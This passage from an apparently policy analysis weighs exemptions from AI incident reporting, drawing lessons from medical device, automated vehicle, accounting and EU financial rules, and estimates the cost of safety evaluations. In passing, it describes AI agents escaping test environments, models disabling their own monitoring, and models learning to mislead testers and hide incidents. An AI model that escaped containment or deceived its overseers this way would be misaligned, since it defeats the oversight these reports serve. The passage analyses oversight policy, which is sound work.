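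This objection defeats a rule that requires developers to report "near misses" without defining them. It is much weaker against a rule that lists observable events, such as an agent using a system without permission, a model disabling its own monitoring, or weights leaving the company's servers. Developers can report repeated events in a single notice that includes a count. A list will miss events that nobody thought of, so the rule also needs a catch-all for anything the developer itself treated as an emergency, such as an event that led staff to call the chief executive in the middle of the night.

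Limited staff are a harder problem. One full-time reader costs little, but that person must be able to tell a trivial escape from an alarming one, and developers pay people with that skill far more than governments do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.), the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, treats the triage of incident information as one of the state's main choices in implementing the law. Arnold and Llerena expect states to rely partly on outside auditors. A state that can't hire or borrow the expertise should probably start with a shorter list of reportable incidents, since even cheap notices are worthless if nobody understands them.

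A near miss is an actual event, since the agent did get out and only the injury is hypothetical. Some opponents still reject collecting any information on harm that has not happened. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected in 2025 that SB 53 made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", the Los Angeles Times reported.

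The most serious objection to a reporting duty is that companies may respond by looking less hard for incidents. Much of California's lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR, and other companies will have noticed. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system the firms that share most attract the most scrutiny. Matias and Zhang believe that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports easier to file. A wider duty to report increases the legal risk of looking for problems, because prosecutors might read the report of each near miss a company detects.

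In response, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours that reward early and candid reports. Takáts recommended a safe harbour for banks for the opposite reason, to stop them from reporting too much out of fear. Both proposals could be right, since a penalty that depends on what a company files will lead it to report too much or too little. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. A developer that ran a reckless test shouldn't escape liability by reporting it, but the report itself need not be used as evidence against the developer.

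Even with legal protection, a developer can't report what its models have hidden from it. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise the problem. Counts of near misses will therefore be too low by an unknown amount, and a falling count may mean safer models or better concealment. Even these counts would be better than the present situation, in which the public learned of 80 incidents from a lawsuit.

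### Moving the line as an event becomes familiar

For any type of event, q changes as people learn about it. The first escape from a test environment may have a high chance of teaching something new, but the fiftieth by the same route will mostly confirm what people already know. Arnold and Llerena expect some types of event to become less important to report once people understand them well, and want regulators to have a narrow power to adjust the list.

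Suppose q starts at 20% for a new type of event and falls by a quarter with each report. After ten reports it is 1.1%, and automatic full reports are no longer worthwhile. After 16 it is 0.2%, which is below the threshold for a notice with occasional follow-up. From then on, a single figure in a quarterly return would be enough.

Quarterly counts should continue even for the most familiar events, because they can show changes that no individual report would. If escapes by a known route fall to zero after a repair and then climb to 30 in a quarter, either the repair has stopped working or a new model can get around it. Either possibility raises q again, so events of that type should once more require individual notices.

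Sometimes the line should fall even if q stays the same. V depends on how much damage the next event could do, which grows as models become more capable and companies give agents access to more systems. If V for a type of event rises from $5 million to $50 million, the line for a notice with follow-up falls to 0.024%, so a type with a q of 0.2%, which had dropped below the old line, is well above the new one.

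Developers will usually push to remove incident types from the list and seldom to add them, and they know more than the authority about which types are already familiar. A cautious rule would remove a type only after several developers had reported it, a fix had worked for more than one of them, and outsiders had been able to check this. Events that injure people should stay on the list however well engineers understand them.

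This kind of adjustment is slow under the state laws because the four categories are written into the statutes, so changing them requires a new bill. After the August hearing, California's lawmakers had less than a month left in their session, and another such event in the autumn would have been judged by the same definition. Singer and colleagues expect California's initial choices to shape its management of AI risk for years. If the line will be hard to move, it is safer to start with it too low, because an authority can see which reports were useless but can't examine the ones it never received.

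## How exemptions have worked in medicine, transport and finance

Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and company accounts have let companies leave information out of their reports, and in several cases someone later published or estimated what they omitted. The best exemptions removed paperwork that a regulator had found useless after years of reading it, while the worst hid injuries from the public or let companies with weak controls go unchecked.

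| Exemption | What companies could leave out | What it saved | What it cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, 1997–2019 | Individual public reports of familiar problems, including injuries | Reviewers' time, never priced | More than six million reports stayed out of public view | Bad |
| Automated vehicles, from 2025 | Duplicates, empty returns and some minor crashes | Up to 12,000 hours a year | A comparison with human drivers, and some minor crashes | Mostly good |
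| Small companies' accounts | An outside audit of internal controls | About $388 million in fees, 2007–2014 | About $719 million in lower earnings | Probably bad |
| Technology failures at EU financial firms | Incidents below set thresholds, unless related ones add up | Not measured | Not measured | Good design, little evidence |

### Six million reports on medical devices

Makers of medical devices in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have killed or seriously injured somebody, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, where doctors and researchers can look up a device's record. From 1997, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some makers, on request, send quarterly summaries of events that were already well known for a particular device instead of reporting each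 one individually.

Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said in June 2019 that the agency had granted 108 of these exemptions so that its reviewers could concentrate on new dangers (*Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*). The programme excluded deaths except in limited circumstances (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*).

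Summary reporting was a sound idea, since under the threshold formula a quarterly count is enough for a familiar event. But the FDA kept the summaries out of MAUDE and let makers use them for injuries as well as malfunctions. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the programme had taken in 1.1 million reports since 2016. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports in the first nine months of 2018 alone, so about four in five concerned injuries.

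The FDA ended the programme that June and released the data. *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, an article by the international investigative journalism group ICIJ, puts the total at more than six million reports, as does the trade publication MedTech Dive. ICIJ found that makers of breast implants had used summary reporting for more than 350,000 apparent injuries. A report does not prove that the device was at fault, and Shuren warns that such reports can be incomplete, duplicated or unverified.

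The FDA never quantified what it saved. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each individual report, six million reports would have taken a million hours, or the work of about 25 full-time staff over 20 years. That is a real saving for a public agency, but the FDA could have made it without keeping the totals secret, because publishing them would not have required reading any more reports.

Outsiders could no longer tell how often a device failed. The FDA pointed out that product labels often described the exempted problems already. But a surgeon who reads on a label that a part sometimes breaks also needs to know whether it breaks in one patient in 100 or one in 10,000. The exemption could also make a worse device look better. If two rival products each injured 1,000 people a year and only one maker had an exemption, a doctor searching MAUDE would have found few or no reports on that maker's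 product and 1,000 on the other.

In 2017 the FDA began to require a public "companion" report with each quarterly summary, stating how many events the summary covered. Even if all 108 exemptions had still been in use, this would have added only 432 short reports a year. The requirement came 20 years late. It also left a problem for researchers, because anyone who counted entries in MAUDE without opening them would still have counted thousands of events as one.

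In 2019 the FDA revoked the last 13 exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. A voluntary programme of quarterly summaries has replaced them and avoids the old programme's main faults. Makers may use it only for certain malfunctions, never for deaths or serious injuries. The summaries appear in MAUDE, and the FDA can still demand individual reports when a public health problem requires them. Shuren says a pilot study showed the programme's value to public health, but gives no figures.

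An AI authority could use the newer rules for familiar events, such as repeated escapes from a test environment by a route that engineers already understand. It would have to decide to publish the counts, because the state laws keep incident reports out of public view from the start. If California's planned annual summary doesn't break down its totals by type of event, a steep rise in one type could be hidden in them, much as device injuries were.

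### Crashes that no longer need a report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Its standing order covers fully automated systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and partially automated systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver watches the road. At first, companies had to report every crash of a fully automated vehicle that caused any damage.

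NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed the duty from 16 June 2025. Three groups of reports dropped out:

1. Crashes of fully automated vehicles with no more than $1,000 of damage, if another vehicle did the hitting and there was no more serious consequence, such as a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a tow.
2. Crashes of partially automated cars that needed a tow truck but caused no death, hospital visit or airbag deployment, and in which no pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck.
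3. Second reports of the same crash from another company with nothing new to add, scheduled updates without new facts, and monthly returns saying that nothing had happened.

The agency also extended its shortest deadline from one day to five. The one-day rule had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often did not start for several days, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Companies usually telephoned about the most striking crashes anyway. Lawmakers who want to cut California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours should ask whether the office receiving the reports could act on them that quickly. If nobody there can act on a report over a weekend, requiring it by Saturday burdens the developer without helping the public. The exception is a notice that could immediately warn other companies' engineers,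 which is worth having on any day.

NHTSA made these cuts after four years of collecting nearly everything. After reading thousands of reports, it concluded that minor "fender bender" crashes were less likely to lead to action (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). If the agency had started with the $1,000 threshold, it would have had no reports of minor crashes on which to base that conclusion.

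### What the crash amendment saved

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. At the agency's average labour cost of about $126 an hour, the reduction of 12,111 hours is worth roughly $1.5 million a year. The average reduction for each of the roughly 110 companies is about 110 hours and $14,000 a year.

Only part of that saving came from the amendment. NHTSA attributes 5,639 hours to paperwork it abolished. The other 6,472 hours reflect both fewer duplicates and the agency's revised estimate of how long an experienced company takes to fill in the form. The remaining duty is cheap, since NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year at two hours each, or about $250 a report.

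Nobody has isolated the amendment's effect on the number of reports. The best available count is from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which removed duplicates and found 2,450 distinct crashes of fully automated vehicles between 2021 and August 2026. Of these, 1,622 dated from 2025 and 2026, or about 80 a month, compared with about 20 a month from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Robotaxi fleets grew enormously over the same period, so the rise does not show that the exemption failed to reduce reporting. Without the exemption, the count would presumably have risen further.

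The share of minor crashes also seems to have stayed high. Jang used a language model to judge which crashes were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. The model selected 36% of the crashes from 2021 to 2024, and the totals imply that it selected only about 20% of those from 2025 and 2026. If the amendment had removed mostly trivial crashes, this share should have risen. The comparison is weak evidence, because the later period includes more than five months before the amendment and the mix of companies changed. Still, NHTSA expects nearly half of its reports on fully automated vehicles to concern the less serious crashes that companies report monthly.

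The amendment exempts far fewer than the 78% of crashes that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. It still requires a report of even a light scrape if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Their earlier study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines*, used the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024.

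### What the crash amendment lost

The new rule treats striking another car differently from being struck, and no data on human drivers make that distinction, so researchers can no longer compare the overall rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers. Waymo (2025), which runs the largest American robotaxi service, stopped publishing that comparison for this reason. The loss is modest, since Waymo already considered that comparison its least trustworthy, and those based on injuries and airbags are unaffected. But exempting part of a category is likely to make the remaining figures hard to compare with older ones. If a state required AI developers to report only those agent escapes that reached another company's systems, a falling count could mean that developers were containing agents better or that more escapes were staying within the developer's own systems.

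Who hit whom is also an imperfect guide to who caused a crash. A robotaxi that brakes sharply for no reason may be hit from behind, and if the damage is slight, its operator no longer has to report the crash. NHTSA accepts that a stationary automated vehicle can contribute to a crash, and relies on reports of more serious crashes to reveal such problems. The evidence from more serious crashes is reassuring so far. Among crashes serious enough to report to the police, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, although the result was not quite statistically significant.

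NHTSA's decision to keep the tow criterion for fully automated vehicles but drop it for partially automated ones is harder to defend. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which only the other vehicle did. The automated vehicle was usually standing still when it was hit, so damage alone would not produce this pattern. Fleet operators send a truck for any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A tow is therefore weak evidence of how serious a robotaxi's crash was. It is probably better evidence for a privately owned car, whose driver could otherwise have driven home. The agency's reason is that a system that does all the driving needs closer oversight, which justifies keeping the criterion for fully automated vehicles but doesn't explain dropping it for partially automated ones.

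NHTSA said the partially automated crashes that no longer had to be reported made up 8% of all those reported under the old criteria, according to an Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2025). Tesla had filed more than 800 of the 1,040 reports on partial automation in the previous 12 months. Outsiders could not tell how many of Tesla's crashes the change would exempt, because the column recording whether a vehicle needed a tow was mostly blank. A regulator that plans to base an exemption on a fact should first require companies to record it.

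The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a law exempted any escape that ended before staff had to shut the model down. A cautious company that shuts models down at the first sign of trouble would file many reports, and a more relaxed company would file few. The number of reports would depend on the companies' habits, as it does under the tow criterion. Habits would matter less if the reporting threshold were unauthorised access to a system.

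### What the public crash record leaves out

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. The agency announced in advance that everything else would be public, reasoning that police forces and crash databases already publish such information. Because the list is fixed, the agency avoids arguing with companies over every field of every report.

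Losing the written description of a crash matters most. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some of them completely. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law prevents it from releasing protected business information, but says it will keep reviewing what companies have withheld.

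Even an unredacted description can mislead. Jang compared the descriptions with the tick-box answers on the same forms. Of 512 reports that named a police agency in the form, at least 237 did not mention it in the description. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but a language model that read only the companies' descriptions identified this in seven. The state AI laws call for a short plain statement from developers of what happened, and these findings suggest adding fixed questions that leave less room for framing, such as which systems the model reached and how long it took staff to notice.

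Companies also escape the duty to report when they don't learn of a crash. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its system but had not designed that programme to send crash information. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may report more crashes only because it has better data links. Consumer Reports wants the duty to apply to any company technically able to detect a crash. NHTSA kept its existing rule, under which the duty starts when the company receives notice from any source.

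NHTSA checks companies' reports of road crashes against police records, news stories and consumer complaints. Aviation has even more overlapping sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, with at least ten other systems supplementing the main one. But if an AI agent escapes inside a developer's network, nobody outside the company sees it, so an authority that exempts such an event from reporting will probably never hear of it. This is a reason to exempt less from AI incident reporting than NHTSA exempts from crash reporting.

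NHTSA also declined to add near misses to its order, saying that reporting them would increase the burden on companies. That argument makes sense for road traffic, where drivers and automated systems constantly avoid collisions. It is weaker for AI while a developer's escapes number in the dozens and each one shows that a barrier failed.

### Small companies without an outside audit

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the audit requirement for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, and in 2010 Congress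 permanently exempted them from it, though they still have to publish their own assessment.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) compares the audit fees that exempt companies saved with the cost of the missing audits. No auditor had checked these companies' controls, so the paper first estimates how many had wrongly told investors that their controls were effective. To find the cost, it then estimates how much worse those companies performed because they left the weaknesses unrepaired, and how long share prices took to reflect the problem.

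They estimate that the fees saved from 2007 to 2014 came to $388 million, compared with $719 million in lower earnings and $935 million in delayed falls in market value. The last two figures should not be added together, because a delayed fall mostly moves money from people who paid too much for the shares to people who sold in time, and part of it reflects the same lost earnings. But the lower earnings alone are nearly twice the fees saved.

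There are reasons to doubt the exact ratio. A company that overlooks its own weaknesses may be badly run in other ways, and an auditor would not have fixed all of those problems. The estimate of savings also leaves out the time company staff would have spent helping the auditor. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) gives some support to exempting small companies. It compared companies just above the $75 million line with those just below, and found that complying with section 404 nearly doubled audit fees. Compliance also led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

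The two studies partly disagree because they cover different years. Iliev studied the rule's first years, when companies were building their systems and auditors were working to a demanding new standard. Regulators replaced that standard with a lighter one in 2007, the year the later study begins. An exemption may therefore be justified while a duty is new and expensive, but not once the work has become routine. The Commission nevertheless widened the American exemption in 2020 to include many companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

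Iliev also found signs that companies had kept themselves under the limit. Once the limit mattered, unusually many had publicly held shares worth slightly less than $75 million. The study therefore sorted companies by their value in 2002, before they knew what the limit would be. A company can reduce the value of its publicly held shares by buying some back or selling them to insiders, without making its accounts any more reliable.

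An AI developer has similar options. It could stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations, or delay signing a large customer until January to keep a year's revenue below $500 million. A few dozen companies staying under a threshold make little difference among thousands of listed companies, but if there are only 15 frontier developers and one avoids the law, the public loses information about a fifteenth of the industry, and possibly about the company with the most to hide. A legislature could weaken the incentive by phasing duties in, so that a developer just below the threshold would face most of them anyway.

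The most useful lesson from the section 404(b) exemption is that investors can easily mistake an unaudited statement for an audited one. Small companies did not need an outside auditor to check their controls, but they still had to state whether those controls worked. Illinois will require outside audits only of large AI developers. A smaller developer that publishes reassuring claims about its safeguards should have to state beside those claims that no auditor has checked them.

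### Thresholds for banks and railways

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Its detailed rules use numerical thresholds instead of a general word like "serious". These include more than 10% of a service's clients or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and losses above €100,000 (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). An incident that affects critical services is major if it crosses two of the thresholds or involves a malicious break-in that could lead to a loss of data.

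DORA also requires firms to assess incidents together if two or more occur within six months and appear to have the same root cause. Suppose a software fault stops payments for 60,000 of a bank's two million clients for an hour in March, and for another 60,000 in May, at a cost of €70,000 each time. Neither failure crosses a threshold alone. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €140,000, which crosses two thresholds, so the bank must report them as one major incident. The exemption therefore covers isolated small incidents, but not recurring ones whose combined effects are large enough to report.

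Gomez and colleagues argue that California's law and the EU AI Act both lack a rule of this kind. California defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident. If criminals used the same weakness in a model to steal $20 million from each of 60 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, above the $1 billion threshold. A developer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

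To test grouping, the researchers applied eight criteria, one of which combined incidents with a shared cause, to ten AI cases. In two cases, the individual events looked too minor to escalate, and the criteria flagged them only after grouping. One involved sexual deepfakes, which a chatbot produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, and the other involved psychological harm to people who talked with AI systems. The test was small and run by the people who designed the criteria, but it shows that a rule that examines events one at a time can miss cases like these.

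Grouping works less well when harm is continuous. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An incident like this has no start date from which to count a 15-day deadline. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud, by recording the usual rate and requiring a report when it changes abnormally. The authority would also need to know the usual rate, because it may itself be far too high.

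Most of DORA's thresholds suit products with customers better than laboratory experiments. An agent that escapes from a test has no clients, and there may be no repair costs. But an authority could adapt some of the measures by counting the hours before staff regained control, the outside systems the agent reached and the organisations that owned them. These are easier to establish than the cost of a disaster that did not happen. DORA has so far produced little evidence on whether its thresholds are set at the right levels.

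Money thresholds need regular adjustment, because inflation otherwise brings smaller and smaller accidents under the rule. The Federal Railroad Administration requires American railways to report train accidents that cause more than a set amount of damage to track and equipment, and it revises the amount with a formula based on wages and equipment prices. NHTSA's threshold is a flat $1,000. At 3% inflation, a dent that costs $800 to repair today will cost more than $1,000 in eight years, and companies will have to report crashes that the agency meant to exempt.

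The railway formula works because a damaged wagon is much the same kind of loss from year to year. A price index can't keep an AI threshold up to date, because developers learn to get more from each computation. Newer models trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations can therefore be more dangerous than older ones and still not be covered by the law. An authority would have to test what models just below the threshold can do and adjust it accordingly.

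### Exemptions for a handful of developers

Exemptions save less when few companies file reports. The crash amendment saved each company about 110 hours a year on average. The same saving across 15 AI developers would total 1,650 hours a year, worth about $208,000 at NHTSA's labour costs or $825,000 at $500 an hour. If a missed lesson costs $5 million, the exemption loses money once it raises the yearly chance of missing one by more than about 4 percentage points, or 17 at $500 an hour. Removing duplicate and empty reports would stay well within that limit, but removing a whole type of event that engineers have seen only a few times probably would not.

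Because there are so few companies, an AI authority also wouldn't need some of the crash order's other ways of saving work. NHTSA uses short forms because it receives thousands of them, and it asks for details later if a crash looks important. An AI authority with a few hundred notices a year could ask about any of them. But it would be harder to protect companies by combining their reports. An industry total hides one carmaker among a hundred, but if only three developers run a certain kind of test and one reports that its model escaped, the other two may be able to work out which one it was.

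Regulators have less experience with new kinds of events. The FDA could call a device problem well understood after seeing it in the same product for years, whereas an AI developer may replace its model within months. An exemption for a familiar AI incident should therefore lapse when a substantially new model comes out, and return only after the developer has shown that the earlier explanation and fix still apply. A simpler safeguard is an expiry date. NHTSA's order expires after three years unless the agency renews it, but one year would be safer for AI because models change so quickly.

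## Evaluations that are expensive to run

A developer may object that a safety evaluation takes too much computing power, staff or time. An exemption on that ground could waive any of three duties: to run the evaluation, to report the result if the developer has already run it, or to disclose that the developer ran none. Reporting a finished evaluation takes far less work than running it, and disclosing that none was run takes one sentence. The objection is therefore a serious reason to waive the first duty, but not the other two.

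The California and New York laws set no minimum standard for a developer's safety plan, so a developer can leave a costly test out of it, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to running evaluations that are at least state of the art and to giving their testers enough computing power for long and repeated runs. An exemption for expensive tests would therefore change little in California but a lot in the EU.

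### What evaluations cost

The best public cost figures are for tests of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, each of which costs money. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. That is less than $2 a run at model providers' September 2025 prices.

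*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the leaderboard's records to calculate the price of testing a single agent. Fees for the benchmarks in the study typically came to about $800, usually with one attempt at each task. A single coding task cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory.

Evaluations can cost more with newer models and longer tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected prices in June 2026 for one pass by each of three leading models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, cost between $715 and $935, and a similar set that includes images cost up to $2,270. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run its o3 model at high effort on a set of reasoning puzzles. At that price, running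 100 tasks five times each would cost $1.5 million.

None of these tests shows whether a model could help someone make a weapon. METR (2026) gives the cost of a real experiment on that question, similar to the hypothetical virus study. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into a group with AI models and a group with only the internet. For eight weeks they practised basic laboratory tasks of the kind needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial cost $1.9 million. There were signs that the models helped with individual steps, but they had no significant effect on how many people completed all three core tasks.

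| Evaluation | Cost | What the price covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on the leaderboard's benchmarks | About $800 | Median fees, usually one attempt per task | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 coding tasks | $715 to $935 | One pass by each of three leading models, June 2026 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, 517 coding tasks | $641 to $2,270 | The same three models | Shi and colleagues |
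| Whole agent leaderboard | About $40,000 | 21,730 runs, September 2025 prices | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Two biology benchmarks | $0.4 million and $2.9 million | One estimate for each benchmark | METR |
| Laboratory uplift trial | $1.9 million | 153 novices, eight weeks, mid-2025 models | METR |

According to METR, money is not the main obstacle to more trials. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, including time to design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit volunteers. Few people have the skills to organise such a study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that these studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. An exemption with a dollar threshold would not account for this difficulty, because a rich company can also lack a qualified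 team.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives the same trend as a fall of 47% a quarter. If prices kept falling at this rate, a developer could run a $1 million test for about $77,000 by waiting a year.

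Gundlach and colleagues found, in data from April 2024 to November 2025, that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to ten-fold a year, while the price of running the best available model rose between three- and 18-fold. Averaged over all the models they tracked, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or increased. The falling price helps only someone who wants last year's score from a cheaper model. A safety evaluation has to test the newest model, at the highest effort an attacker might use, and on tasks hard enough to show its limits.

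Evaluations can become more expensive even as computing gets cheaper. If a fixed amount of computing becomes 13 times cheaper, but the newest model uses 40 times as much to complete a harder test, the cost of the test roughly triples. Developers of evaluations also have to pay for new benchmarks when models become too capable for the old ones. METR notes that models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks, often within months of publication.

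The evidence for falling prices is also weakest for the tests that matter most here. Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and none requires an agent to work for hours in a computer system. For SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues had so few prices that their estimate is consistent with no fall. Falling AI prices probably help laboratory trials least, since much of their cost is for people and facilities. A legislature shouldn't assume that these tests will become cheaper, whether it is granting an exemption or refusing one.

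### Who can afford a million-dollar study

The fullest state duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million study is 0.2% of that amount, and the Active Site trial, at $1.9 million, would be about 0.4%. For the largest developers, the expense would be very small. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.9 million every 25 minutes.

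Developers can reply that one study is never enough. Suppose a company at the threshold needs five studies, one for each kind of danger, at $2 million each. If it repeats them for four releases a year, it pays $40 million, which is 8% of its revenue and a larger share of any profit. This is a fair objection to repeating every expensive test for every release, but a weak one to running each test once, which would cost $10 million, or 2% of revenue.

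Delaying a release may cost more than the trial itself. If a new model would earn $100 million a year, holding it back for an eight-week trial costs about $15 million in sales. METR reports that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. But a developer can test a model while its own staff are using it. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model in internal use for at least six weeks before announcing it. An almost finished version would not match the released model exactly, but testing it would give much better evidence than running no trial.

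For smaller organisations, the same $1 million is a barrier. It would consume half the budget of a university research group with $2 million a year, and 20% of the revenue of an open-weight developer (one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download) with sales of $5 million. The state laws already exempt most such organisations, because they apply only above 10^26 operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the training run described earlier, with ten thousand chips working for 116 days, costs about $56 million. A company that has paid for that run can afford a $1 million study. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so a training run at that threshold would cost about $5.6 million, and the study would add about 18%. A small developer there could have a case for relief.

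The Code of Practice lets small firms put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for support or resources to arrange outside evaluation. The support is the better idea, because running an evaluation costs more than reporting it.

Universities are also important readers of developers' reports. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the cost of benchmarking is shutting academics out of independent testing. A research group with $50,000 a year for computing would spend four-fifths of it on repeating the Holistic Agent Leaderboard once. If a developer skips an expensive test, outsiders probably won't be able to run it instead.

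### Fewer tasks and shorter runs

A developer can often cut the cost of a test without dropping it. Ndzomga's method does this by running new agents only on the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. These tasks provide the most information about an agent's ability. If agents pass a task with probability p, the information it provides is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task that half of agents pass and about 0.02 for one that only 2% pass.

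The short test used 44% to 70% fewer tasks than the full one. On benchmarks with enough tasks of middling difficulty, its ranking of agents closely matched the full test's, with an average correlation of 0.94 and a lowest of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. The method needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents to be reliable.

Short tests predicted actual scores much less well than they predicted rankings. Ndzomga found that, with the best way of choosing tasks, a short test explained 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest setting but 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. A ranking is enough for a company choosing between two coding assistants, but a regulator needs to know whether a model can break into a power station, however it ranks. The method also discards the tasks that nearly every agent fails, which are the ones where a dangerous new ability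 would first appear. Ndzomga advises against using it for absolute claims about capability, and recommends running the full test after any large jump in performance.

Shi and colleagues instead save money within each task. They trained a program on the records of earlier agents to predict at each step whether a run would succeed or fail, and to stop the run once the prediction was confident enough. In one example, an agent fixed a software bug at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps checking its work. Across three benchmarks, the method removed 13% to 26% of steps, its predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, and each agent's measured success rate changed by only one or two percentage points on average.

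An error of that size matters more when success is rare. On SWE-bench Verified, the program stopped about 35% of runs and was right about 95% of the time. If the same happened in a test with 100 dangerous tasks, it would stop 35 and be wrong about roughly two of them. A model that could do two of the tasks might then appear able to do none. The program also learns from older agents, so it may treat an unfamiliar route to success as a failure. Stopping early also hides what the agent would have done next, which is a serious loss in a test of whether the agent tries to escape.

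These methods also save too little to support a large developer's claim of hardship. Ndzomga's method saved about $447 per agent across six benchmarks, which would help a doctoral student, but a company with $500 million in revenue does not need it. Developers can best use these methods for frequent checks during training, then run the full test before release.

### Old results and similar models

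Companies can also save money by not repeating work. The Code of Practice lets a company reuse the parts of an earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate, refer to reports it has already filed, and cover several models in one report if they can only be understood together. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) propose a shared database of trusted results, because organisations now spend money reproducing each other's tests.

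An old result describes only the model version, scaffold and safeguards that were tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so a result listed under the right name may be for a different model. Abbas and colleagues check their copies of published tests against the original scores and investigate any gap of more than 5%. They often have to investigate because the original publications leave out settings. A model can also become more useful after release as people build tools for it. A reused result should therefore come with the exact model version, the settings and the date, and should expire.

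The Code goes further and lets a company rely on a different model that has already passed. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, such as biological weapons, if it meets three conditions:

1. the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm;
2. the new model scores no higher than the older one on light, state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk;
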